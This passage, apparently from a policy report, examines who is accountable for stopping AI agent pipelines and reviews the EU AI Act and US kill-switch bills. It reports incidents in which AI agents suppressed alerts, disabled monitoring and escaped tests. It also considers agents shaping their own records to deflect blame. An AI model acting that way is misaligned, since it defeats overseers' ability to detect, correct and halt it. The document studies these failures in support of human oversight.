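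If the allegation is true, OpenAI knew almost at once, and it owned the run and everything around it. Either it didn't rate this alert as severe enough for its half-hour rule, or people didn't follow the rule. In August it had said it was working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff failed to respond, and a working version might have saved most of the two hours. Of all the cases here, this one looks most like plain negligence, though the alert's rating could change that judgement.

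In October, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI had found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rule that gives staff half an hour to respond to an alert is useless if the alert never arrives. Monitoring therefore has to run where the agents can't reach it, and somebody has to check on it even when there are no alerts, which is Goodin's second requirement.

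California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, and asked the court to order changes. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". No court has tested any of these claims. If they are true, a forum in Bovens's sense has asked for an explanation and not received one, and the 50 or more unreported incidents could include other cases in which agents were stopped late.

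OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta support the last point for escapes, but not for the run that OpenAI's staff left going on 27 June or the tests that it restarted on 7 July. People at OpenAI made those decisions and could have decided otherwise.

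## Corporate, hierarchical, collective and individual accountability applied to a pipeline

California sued OpenAI as a company, so it didn't first have to identify the employee who should have kept the tests switched off on 7 July. A parliamentary committee might have summoned the chief executive instead, and OpenAI might have disciplined its on-call staff. Each choice gives different people a reason to stop the system next time. Bovens describes four such strategies for a forum dealing with the problem of many hands, and he doesn't consider them equally good.

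### The four strategies

In corporate accountability, the forum treats the organisation as a single actor. Bovens says courts and regulators often do this because they can hold the organisation to account directly, without worrying much about which official met which criterion of responsibility. Most Western countries accept that companies can be liable in civil, administrative and criminal law, but they are more lenient with the state. When Bovens wrote in 2007, only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted the criminal liability of both central and local government, so a ministry running the insurer's pipeline might have escaped a prosecution that the insurer would face.

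Thompson thinks we can fine organisations whether or not they count as moral agents, but he objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Individual members also bear much of the punishment and have to carry out the reforms, so the forum is still dealing with individuals.

In hierarchical accountability, the minister or director answers to the outside world for everything, while the lower ranks hide behind her "broad shoulders", as Bovens puts it. She can then question her subordinates, and they can question theirs, so a middle manager is an actor towards her boss and a forum towards her staff. Most public organisations officially work this way.

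According to Wikisum, Thompson argued in 1980 that superiors don't control their subordinates well enough to be morally responsible for everything those subordinates do. He was also suspicious of how readily politicians accept "full responsibility". In 2014 he wrote that a leader who does this typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for the people responsible often stops there.

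Under collective accountability, the forum may pick any member and hold that person accountable for what the whole organisation did. Bovens grants that this quickly solves the practical problem, but thinks it is hard to reconcile with modern moral and legal intuitions. In his example of fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, it matters a lot whether someone was the director who ordered the secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them or a statistician who was just processing data. He would use the strategy only in special cases, such as a small cabinet whose members decide everything together. According to Wikisum, Thompson similarly objects that we normally blame people less if they protested against a bad decision, which a collective verdict can't take into account.

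Individual accountability means judging each person by what they contributed, whatever their formal position. Medical disciplinary tribunals do this when they assess how far one doctor's treatment met professional standards. Bovens considers it morally far more adequate than the hierarchical and collective strategies. He had reached much the same view in his 1998 book, *The Quest for Responsibility*, with one condition. The Portobello Bookshop's page on the book describes individual accountability as his most promising solution, "but only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly". The obvious weakness is that the forum again has to find out who did what.

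Bovens's moral objections to the hierarchical and collective strategies apply mainly when the forum passes judgement. A regulator could therefore ask the chief executive for an explanation and still punish only the people at fault.

An organisation may also face several forums at once, each with its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. If the insurer halted its pipeline, a financial regulator might approve while a consumer group complained about late payments. If an engineer expects criticism from one of them whatever she does, she has little reason to act quickly.

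### The insurer under each strategy

Suppose the assessment team finds the 12.6% overpayment and one of its analysts reports it to her manager, who does nothing. The pipeline runs for another twenty working days, paying 500 claims a day, and the insurer loses about €1.26 million. As before, the payments team has the passwords, only the head of claims may suspend payments, and an outdated plan gives the intake team the job of stopping the pipeline.

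| Strategy | Who answers for not stopping it | Could they have stopped it? | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The insurer | Yes, if its teams had worked together | Managers assign the duty, if the fine is large enough for them to care |
| Hierarchical | The chief executive | Yes, but she didn't know about the error | Demand reports, or apologise early |
| Collective | Any employee the regulator picks | Usually not | Watch colleagues, or avoid working on the pipeline |
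| Individual | Each person, for their own part | Only by getting others to do theirs | Do one's own part and keep proof of it |

Corporate accountability holds the insurer responsible, as the only party that had everything it needed to stop the pipeline. But if the regulator fines the insurer €2 million and the insurer passes the cost on to 400,000 policyholders, each of them pays €5 and the managers may lose nothing. The fine would make the company better at stopping the pipeline only if someone inside it, such as the board, then asked why nobody had done so.

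Under the hierarchical strategy, the chief executive could question the head of claims, who could question the teams. This would probably reveal that the intake team's outdated plan covered only model 1. But she could just as easily apologise on the first day and hope the regulator drops the matter, and then nobody would find out. Her authority is also limited to her own company. If vendor B's agent is still booking repairs, she can invoke the contract, but she can't give orders to B's engineers.

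The collective strategy is worst for the analyst, because the regulator could pick her to answer for the whole loss even though she reported the error. Her colleagues would learn that reporting an error doesn't protect them. But it might be reasonable to hold a night shift of three engineers collectively to account if they share one screen and one stop button, because any of them could act and each can see whether the others have.

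The individual strategy would treat the analyst well. Her manager would have to explain why he ignored her report, and the leader of the intake team would have to explain why she never tested her plan. The payments engineer could reply that nobody told him about the error. These answers are fair, but the charges are small. Someone who sent a late email or left a plan untested doesn't feel responsible for €1.26 million, and so may not be much more careful next time.

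A forum can use more than one strategy. The regulator could fine the insurer, because it has the money to repay policyholders, and discipline the manager for ignoring the report. Thompson would not object to this, since he criticized relying on the corporate strategy alone.

### How sharing can thin responsibility out

*The duality of shared responsibility* (Nollkaemper, 2018) explains why sharing responsibility among everyone involved can fail. It concerns international law, which usually holds each state responsible only for its own wrongs. This works badly when states act together. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru and exhausted its natural resources, but Nauru sued only Australia at the International Court of Justice. If the court had held only Australia responsible, it would have been unclear whether Australia should pay for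 all three. Sharing the responsibility seems fairer.

Nollkaemper argues that sharing responsibility closes such gaps but creates others. He quotes Bovens's 1998 remark that when more people share responsibility, "the discrete responsibility of every individual diminishes proportionately". People who expect little blame for a harm have less reason to prevent it. Duties to prevent harm are especially vulnerable, because they often fall on a group without it being clear which member has to act. Nollkaemper cites David Miller's warning that an undistributed duty is "likely to be discharged by nobody" unless somebody allocates it.

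The parties can also blur responsibility on purpose. They may bring in so many partners that outsiders can't tell who did what, or they may put all the blame on one partner. After the 1995 genocide in Srebrenica, the Netherlands and the United Nations each effectively blamed the other for evicting people from the UN compound. Meta, one of the developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests, did something similar, with much less at stake, when it called the fault a misconfiguration by Irregular.

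A small calculation illustrates the thinning. Suppose that comparing payments with documents would cost an engineer €2,000 worth of her own time, and that if nobody does it, the insurer will deduct either €12,000 split equally among the engineers' bonuses or €12,000 from each bonus.

| Engineers | Each one's share, if the insurer splits the penalty | Chance that nobody checks, if each would lose €12,000 |
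|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12,000 | 0% |
| 2 | €6,000 | 2.8% |
| 4 | €3,000 | 9.2% |
| 8 | €1,500 | 12.9% |

With eight engineers and a split penalty, each would lose less by skipping the check than by doing it, even if she were certain that nobody else would do it. Charging each engineer the full penalty fixes this but creates a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants the check done but would prefer that someone else do it. If the engineers can't coordinate, then in equilibrium each is indifferent between checking and not checking. That happens when the chance that all the others fail to check is 2,000/12,000, or one in six. With two engineers, each therefore skips the check with probability 1/6, and both skip it with probability 1/36, or 2.8%. With more engineers, each relies more on the rest, and the chance that nobody checks rises towards one in six.

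Real people are less calculating than this, but the insurer could remove the dilemma by assigning the check to one engineer and different work to the other seven.

This is also the simplest remedy Nollkaemper mentions, a regime that specifies in advance who has to do what. Where no such regime exists or it fails, he considers three principles that would each make every contributor responsible:

- States are responsible for the same wrongful act if they commit it through a common body, as when the UK and the US jointly ran the occupation authority in Iraq.
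- States are responsible when their separate wrongs combine into one harm. In the Corfu Channel case, Yugoslavia had allegedly laid mines and Albania hadn't warned anyone, and the court held Albania responsible for the resulting damage and deaths.
- States are responsible simply for taking part in a joint action that causes harm.

The first principle is the best established and the third the least, although the third would do the most to reduce the diffusion of responsibility. If the second principle were applied to the insurer by analogy, it would not cover the vendors, because supplying a model whose output is 3% too high isn't a wrong when the contract allows 5%. Only the third would cover them, but Nollkaemper finds few if any cases in which international courts have accepted the third principle.

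He also admits that cooperation sometimes requires blurred responsibility, since states may agree to help only if they can't easily be blamed for the result. A vendor might likewise refuse to sell to an insurer that wanted to hold it responsible for every failure of the pipeline.

### The nearest human

Giving one person the duty to stop the pipeline keeps responsibility from being spread too thinly, but that person may be blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the closest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

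One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Early accounts put much of the blame on operators who had trusted their instruments.

The insurer could easily build a crumple zone of its own. Suppose it names a night engineer in the emergency plan and gives her a stop button. She presses it at 2 a.m. and the screen shows the pipeline as stopped, but an unregistered copy keeps paying claims until morning. Investigators will find her name on the plan, but they should ask whether another competent engineer would have done better with the same button and screen. If not, they should ask who gave her the button and whether anyone had tested it.

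A human reviewer can be a crumple zone even when her role is openly assigned. If the insurer has one clerk approve all 500 payments in an eight-hour day, she has about 58 seconds for each, even without breaks. She can't total the loss from the original documents in that time, so she will mostly approve whatever the pipeline proposes. The insurer can still say that a human approved every payment.

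Both arrangements fail Bovens's condition that individuals must have a chance to behave responsibly, because the engineer has no working way to stop the pipeline and the clerk has no time to check anything.

### Named duties in British banks

Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to allocate a list of "prescribed responsibilities" to particular senior managers, as the Bank of England explains. One of these is responsibility for the firm's compliance with the rules on outsourcing. A senior manager must also take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with the regulator's requirements. Because she answers for her own efforts, the regime is closer to Bovens's individual strategy than to his hierarchical one, even though it applies to people near the top.

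The case closest to a multi-vendor pipeline is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB moved its IT services to a new platform, and customers had trouble with online, telephone and mobile banking. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the direct causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. TSB did not return to normal until December, and paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

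TSB had outsourced much of the work to SABIS, and Abarca was responsible for that relationship. According to the regulator's notice, quoted by The Stack, SABIS admitted to a gap in its controls "which was proving difficult to close". Eight weeks before the move, TSB still hadn't ensured that the way SABIS managed its own suppliers complied with TSB's policy. The bank went ahead with the move before the problems were fully resolved.

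The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) fined Abarca £116,600 for breaking the rule on reasonable steps, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. The authority had already fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million. Abarca's fine, about 0.4% of the bank's, seems proportionate for one person and would still be a large sum to most chief information officers.

Abarca could probably have done something about the migration. He may not have been able to repair SABIS's controls himself, but he could have withheld the assurance he gave TSB's board about them, which might have delayed the move. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the authority found he shouldn't have given that assurance in the way he did. He was the most senior executive responsible for the bank's IT, and the authority fined him for failing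 to do his own job rather than for someone else's coding error, so he doesn't fit the description of a moral crumple zone.

The case also exposes a weakness in the regime, which is meant to make one person responsible for each duty. According to Taylor Wessing's *Ex-CIO fined for bank IT migration failures* (2023), Abarca and another senior manager shared responsibility for complying with the outsourcing rules. If an insurer made its heads of claims and IT jointly responsible for stopping its pipeline, each could leave the test to the other.

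Evidence that the regime changes behaviour is thin. In an evaluation the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved how individuals behaved, but they were answering their own supervisor. Enforcement has been slow. A freedom of information request showed 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes. Yet Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) describes the Abarca fine as the first of its kind, seven years after the regime began and five after the migration. A manager who expects a penalty that late may well have moved to another job by then. (Few penalties might also mean that managers are behaving well, and the figures can't settle which explanation is right.)

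Macfarlanes also asks whether the authority might one day hold a senior manager liable for her staff's failings. The regime would then resemble the hierarchical strategy, and Thompson's objection would apply, since no manager controls her staff completely. It would be safer to keep judging the manager on what she herself did. For the insurer's head of claims, reasonable steps might include getting written confirmation that vendor B will cancel its jobs on request, watching a stand-down drill, and refusing, until a drill has succeeded, to tell the board that the pipeline can be stopped.

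### Who watches the design

Naming someone to stop the pipeline doesn't ensure that the duty, the passwords and the emergency plan still match after two years of changes. Keeping them matched is a job for overseers with what Thompson calls design responsibility. Before the organisation appoints them, investigators separate individual mistakes in the last failure from defects in the structure. Thompson wants new offices with this oversight as their main task, because he doesn't think adding a line to existing job descriptions is enough. He admits it is ironic to address a problem of many hands by adding more of them.

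In the first step, investigators have to name who did what, even if they don't want to punish anyone. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to do this. It blamed a "failure of imagination" and reported that information hadn't been shared, without identifying who had failed to share it. Someone redesigning the agencies couldn't tell from this whether an official had performed badly or had a job nobody could have done well. Similarly, if the insurer's report on the overpayments recorded only that "the finding was not passed on", readers wouldn't know whether a manager had ignored an email or the reporting line had led to nobody.

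Thompson's two requirements for overseers, independence and knowledge, rule out the two volitional excuses, pressure and ignorance. For him, independence includes freedom from conflicting duties as well as from bribes. The US agency that regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster was also supposed to promote drilling, and he thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed regulation even if no official had been corrupt. The government later split the agency into three. If the insurer's head of claims gets a bonus that depends on how fast claims go out, he has a similar conflict, and somebody else should decide whether the stop is good enough.

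Thompson uses the term "horizontal responsibility" for splitting tasks between bodies of equal rank. The second body can bring a different perspective. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Alaska got a citizens' advisory council, and the commission on the Deepwater Horizon proposed one for any new regulatory structure. At the insurer, a panel of policyholders could serve as the second body, since both errors and delays harm them. The two bodies can disagree, so Thompson suggests regular joint meetings and a rule about which has priority. For an emergency stop the rule should be simple. For instance, either body could halt the pipeline, but both would have to agree to restart it.

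The alternative is vertical responsibility, in which a higher body oversees a lower one. This tends to duplicate the lower body's work, and there is no natural limit to the layers of oversight. For example, if a risk committee rechecks the engineers' stop tests, perhaps an audit committee should recheck the risk committee's work.

Thompson thinks one can avoid this by giving the higher body a different job, and gives the example of the credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, the agencies gave their highest ratings to some very risky mortgage-backed securities. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency with strict standards would soon have lost its clients. Rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, and some of the agencies' own analysts knew that the securities were almost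 worthless. A 2006 law strengthened the powers of the SEC, the US financial regulator, but barred it from examining the substance of the ratings. Investors had no reason to pay for their own ratings, because others could use them for free.

In 2010 the US Senate adopted an amendment under which an independent board, made up of investors and others from the industry, would assign a rating agency to each new issue of these securities according to the agency's competence and record. The banks would still pay for the rating, whether or not they liked it. The board wouldn't rate anything itself, so it wouldn't duplicate the agencies' work, and the record of its choices could show which people in an agency weren't following best practice. Congress dropped the amendment from the final law, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

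A similar conflict of interest arises when an AI vendor picks and pays the firm that safety-tests its model. The insurer could copy the Senate's proposal by having its risk department choose who runs each stop test on vendor B's agent, with B paying the tester regardless of the result. Vendors may not accept this from a single insurer, but a group of insurers that buy from the same vendors would have more bargaining power.

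Thompson's board shortens the regress but doesn't end it, because somebody still has to appoint its members and notice if they favour lax agencies. A short chain can end with a forum outside the organisation, such as a court or a regulator. At the insurer, it would probably be enough for a named overseer to report each year to the financial regulator on who can stop the pipeline and when they last showed that they could.

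### Could a model answer for itself?

The remaining candidate is the software. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what a software agent would need to take part in accountability, both by giving accounts to others and by demanding them. They divide the process into phases in which the agent reports what it did, the other party questions it, and that party then judges and may impose a sanction or another remedy.

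Their invented example is an earthquake relief operation run by robots and drones under a human operator. A delivery robot makes way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map, and brings supplies hours late. The operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour, tells the drones to postpone maintenance so they can map more often, and sends a large drone with the supplies. Several drones later break down for lack of maintenance. A supervisor questions the operator and learns that they had not consulted a technician.

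The robots' answers are useful in this story, and a claims pipeline could supply similar ones. An orchestrator that logged why it switched to a substitute for model 4 would save investigators a lot of time. But people supply all the remedies in the story. They give the robots new rules, as engineers would for any faulty program, and only the human operator is held to account for poor judgement.

Bovens counts something as accountability only if the actor may face consequences. Retraining a model or cancelling its credentials could count as a consequence, but people adjust their conduct in advance to avoid a fine, dismissal or ruined reputation because they care about money, work and what others think of them. Cranefield and Oren answer that a rational software agent would put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This could work for an agent whose designers gave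 it a penalty to avoid. The designers would then be choosing its incentives, which Bovens would call control, and they could be asked to explain a bad choice. Cranefield and Oren treat the choice of sanctions and remedies as an open research problem.

Sanctions are especially ill-suited to a failure to stop. The insurer's harshest sanction against an orchestrator that kept running would be to shut it down, which somebody should have been able to do already. A model also cannot repay €1.26 million. Of the remedies the paper lists, which include compensation and guarantees that a failure won't happen again, a software agent could at best help to correct the error, for example by recalculating the inflated claims.

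An agent that did care about sanctions, having been trained to avoid them, might learn to write its records with an inquiry in mind, as clerks who fear blame sometimes do. Cranefield and Oren's proposal would allow this, because the agent decides what to record and how to summarise the record for whoever is questioning it. OpenAI's agents could reportedly suppress alerts even without the threat of a sanction. So the insurer can use its orchestrator's explanations as leads, but it should keep the logs where the orchestrator can't edit them. The engineer responsible for stopping the pipeline should be the one who answers the regulator's questions.

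## Who must be able to stop an AI system under current and proposed law

Very little law would require the insurer to appoint an engineer responsible for stopping its pipeline, and without one, a regulator has no such person to question. The EU AI Act has a rule about stop buttons, but the rule doesn't apply yet. Members of the US Congress proposed several bills on the subject in the summer of 2026, but none had become law by the end of September.

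The same four questions apply to each of these texts: who must be able to stop something, what they must be able to stop, who decides to stop it, and who tests beforehand that the stop works. The thing to be stopped could be a model, a system or a deployment, meaning one organisation's use of a system. In the insurer's case, if vendor A switches off its model for every customer, the orchestrator may send the claims to a substitute. Stopping the system means halting all four models, the orchestrator and the payment tool. Stopping the deployment means this insurer stops using them on its customers' claims, even if another insurer runs the same software.

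### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The rules on stopping a system cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028. Both dates are later than lawmakers first planned.

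The European Commission publishes the EU AI Act article by article. Article 14 covers human oversight, Article 20 faulty systems, Article 25 suppliers and Article 26 deployers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the first duty on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, disregard or reverse the output, and interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to set up. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that its system needs less oversight.

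Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together, the two articles cover most of the four conditions for being answerable for stopping a system. Training and the provider's information should give the overseer the knowledge, the stop button gives her the means, and the deployer must give her the authority.

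The overseer's assigned duty is the weak point, because neither article obliges her personally to stop the system. That duty belongs to the deployer as an organisation. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use without undue delay and inform the provider and the national regulator. A deployer that wants one person to be responsible for a failure to stop the system must write that into her job description.

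Gardhouse and colleagues see a bigger gap. On their reading, providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but deployers don't have to put those measures in place. This seems slightly too strong. Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system as instructed, and it leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording implies that deployers must implement the measures. Still, if the instructions only call for a qualified person on duty, a deployer could comply without a working way to stop the system.

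They also doubt that some traditional ways of stopping a system suit AI agents. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has specified its triggers in advance, and agents get into situations nobody foresaw. Rolling an agent back requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none once it has done something irreversible. The first objection applies much less to a person with a button, who can react to something she has never seen before. The second is harder to answer, because the insurer can't undo payment orders that its bank has accepted. Article 14 requires a halt of "the system", which probably doesn't include another company's payment run.

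The provider must assess whether a high-risk system conforms to the Act before supplying it. For most Annex III uses, the provider makes this assessment itself, without an outside body. At that point the deployer may not yet have connected the system to its own accounts, queues and bank, and no article clearly requires anyone to repeat the assessment after the deployer does so.

### Withdrawing a system or a model

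Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. This duty applies in more cases than the deployer's duty to suspend use. If a system is less accurate than its provider declared but endangers nobody, the provider must act, but the deployer need not suspend it.

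If the provider does nothing, authorities can carry out unannounced inspections, get access to documents and, under some conditions, source code, and order a system withdrawn or recalled, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. In certain cases an authority must ensure that a system leaves the market, and it can ask other companies to block the interface through which customers reach it. These powers could work well against a vendor that ignores its regulator. But they require an investigation first, so they can help with a system that has been causing trouble for weeks but not with one that an engineer needs to stop immediately.

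The authorities also have few staff. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI. Gardhouse and colleagues compare it with METR, which had 30 staff to evaluate essentially one kind of risk. An office of that size is unlikely to test stop buttons routinely.

Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, ahead of the rules for high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers of the most capable models can comply. They must assess risks including loss of control of the model, and restrict or withhold deployment if they find a risk unacceptable. But Gardhouse and colleagues found that the code provides little guidance on controlling a running agent and none on model-level emergency stops.

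### Suppliers outside the main categories

The Act sorts companies into model providers, system providers and deployers, and gives each its own duties. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents don't fit this scheme because responsibility, control and knowledge are spread across the several parties that shape what an agent does. No party sees all the risks or is responsible for all of them. The Act assumes that a company further down the chain can manage the risks using what its suppliers disclose. But a company that can't monitor or override an agent lacks the practical means to do what the law requires.

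They consider tool suppliers the hardest case. A payment service or search tool can determine how much harm an agent can do, yet its maker is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) likewise describes real supply chains as far more complex and dynamic than the regulation's roles.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

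Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will produce enough cooperation. They may be right in practice, but Article 25 could do more for stopping than they suggest. Vendor B's agent can keep working by itself, so a provider that builds it into a high-risk system can't offer a way to halt the system unless B lets the provider cancel the agent's jobs. The power to cancel is then arguably one of the "capabilities" that the agreement has to specify, and a contract that omits it would fall short of Article 25. A small company may lack bargaining power and have to accept whatever a large vendor offers, but model terms with a cancellation clause would help.

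Suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence don't have to make such an agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. *Recital 89* only encourages these developers to document their work well. The exemption matters less when a company runs an open-source orchestrator on its own machines, because it has the code and can build the stop itself.

The second exception applies when a company turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to grade exams. That company becomes the provider in place of the original one, which must still hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying, such as in its terms, that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

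When agents with different owners interact on an open network, the owners may have no contract with one another. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that governing such settings requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single party can obtain. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report. An official might then be able to identify the agents involved in an incident, but each owner would still have to withdraw their own.

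### Liability without a duty to stop

Other laws set out who pays for damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable for the damage it causes, even without proof that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's maker had agreed to include it. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves.

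Suppose a home heating system relies on models from two other companies, and defects in both models together overheat a boiler and cause €60,000 of damage to a house. The owner can recover the full amount from any of the three companies. If one of the model makers is bankrupt, the other companies bear the loss. This largely solves the problem of many hands for the owner, because she doesn't need to work out how much each company contributed to the damage.

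All three companies have a reason to want the heating system off, but the directive doesn't give any of them the job of stopping it or access to the others' software. Each may hope to recover from the other two part of any compensation it pays, which weakens its reason to act. Stopping the system can also carry a small risk, because a court deciding whether a product was defective may take a recall into account. A recall doesn't by itself create a presumption that the product was defective.

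Joint liability also applies only to companies that are each liable themselves. If each model met a sensible specification and only the combination was dangerous, a court might find none of the models defective. The company that combined them would then pay alone. This seems fair, since that company was in the best position to test the combination.

### Bills in the US Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would cover companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to remain able to refuse new requests, cut off users,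 block suspicious accounts, reduce the system's computing power, disable single capabilities or shut the model down.

A covered company could presumably use these means at any time. In an emergency, the secretary of Homeland Security could also order the company to use them, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The triggers include an AI system that sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out, and officials could use audits and inspections to check that it had. Anadolu doesn't list a drill before an emergency among these checks.

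Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company at the $500 million threshold would owe a year's revenue from its model after 25 days. Even the lower rate would come to $730 million over a year, so building the switch would be much cheaper.

Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, so developers need a way to stop it and the government needs clear authority to make them do so. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the minimum the rule requires and stop competing on safety. The Reason article raises the concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to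 the Hugging Face attack.

That last complaint is probably mistaken, because the draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Thierer's point about speed is much stronger. OpenAI learned that the agents were its own only after the attack was over, so no official could have ordered a shutdown in time. But this counts against the emergency order more than against the duty to maintain a switch, since a tested means of shutting down the whole model family would have helped OpenAI's staff in July.

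It isn't clear that the bill would have required a kill switch, though. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which had no customers and so earned no revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also describes the emergency power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and might close this gap, for example by also counting a developer's unreleased models.

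The government can also bring about a shutdown without such a law, as the Commerce Department did with its order to Anthropic in June. A statute that lists the conditions for a shutdown and requires a proportionate response might therefore limit officials' power as well as add to it, which critics of government kill switches should welcome.

Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to equip it with a kill switch, and the companies, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request. He wanted a bipartisan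 committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay.

Paul's question concerns outages as well as red tape. If the duty falls only on whoever sells the model, the doctors don't have to build a shutdown mechanism, but their prescription software may stop working when the seller shuts the model down. Anadolu reports that the AI Kill Switch Act could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. For the insurer, this would keep claims moving during a shutdown at vendor A, but the overpayments would also continue if the earlier version had the same 3% bias.

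Two other bills address questions that both kill-switch bills largely leave open. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how organisations can find the agents they have, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether that is an accepted use. It is the only one of these bills aimed mainly at the organisations where agents run, which need to know what agents they have before they can stop them. But the institute's guidelines are normally binding only if another rule adopts them. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also have the government license independent organisations to assess how AI companies respond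 to the risks they detect, so an outsider might check whether a company can stop its own models.

| | Who must be able to stop | What | Who decides | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider supplies the means, deployer appoints overseers | A high-risk system | Overseer or deployer | Mostly the provider, before supply |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | A system it has supplied | Provider, or an authority if it fails to act | Unclear |
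| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the largest commercial models | A model, or access to it | Developer, or Homeland Security in an emergency | Officials, after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | A model | The company | Unclear |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations that follow the guidelines | Agents in use | The organisation | Unclear |
| Frontier Act | AI developers | A company's AI development | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | Licensed assessors, who review company practices |

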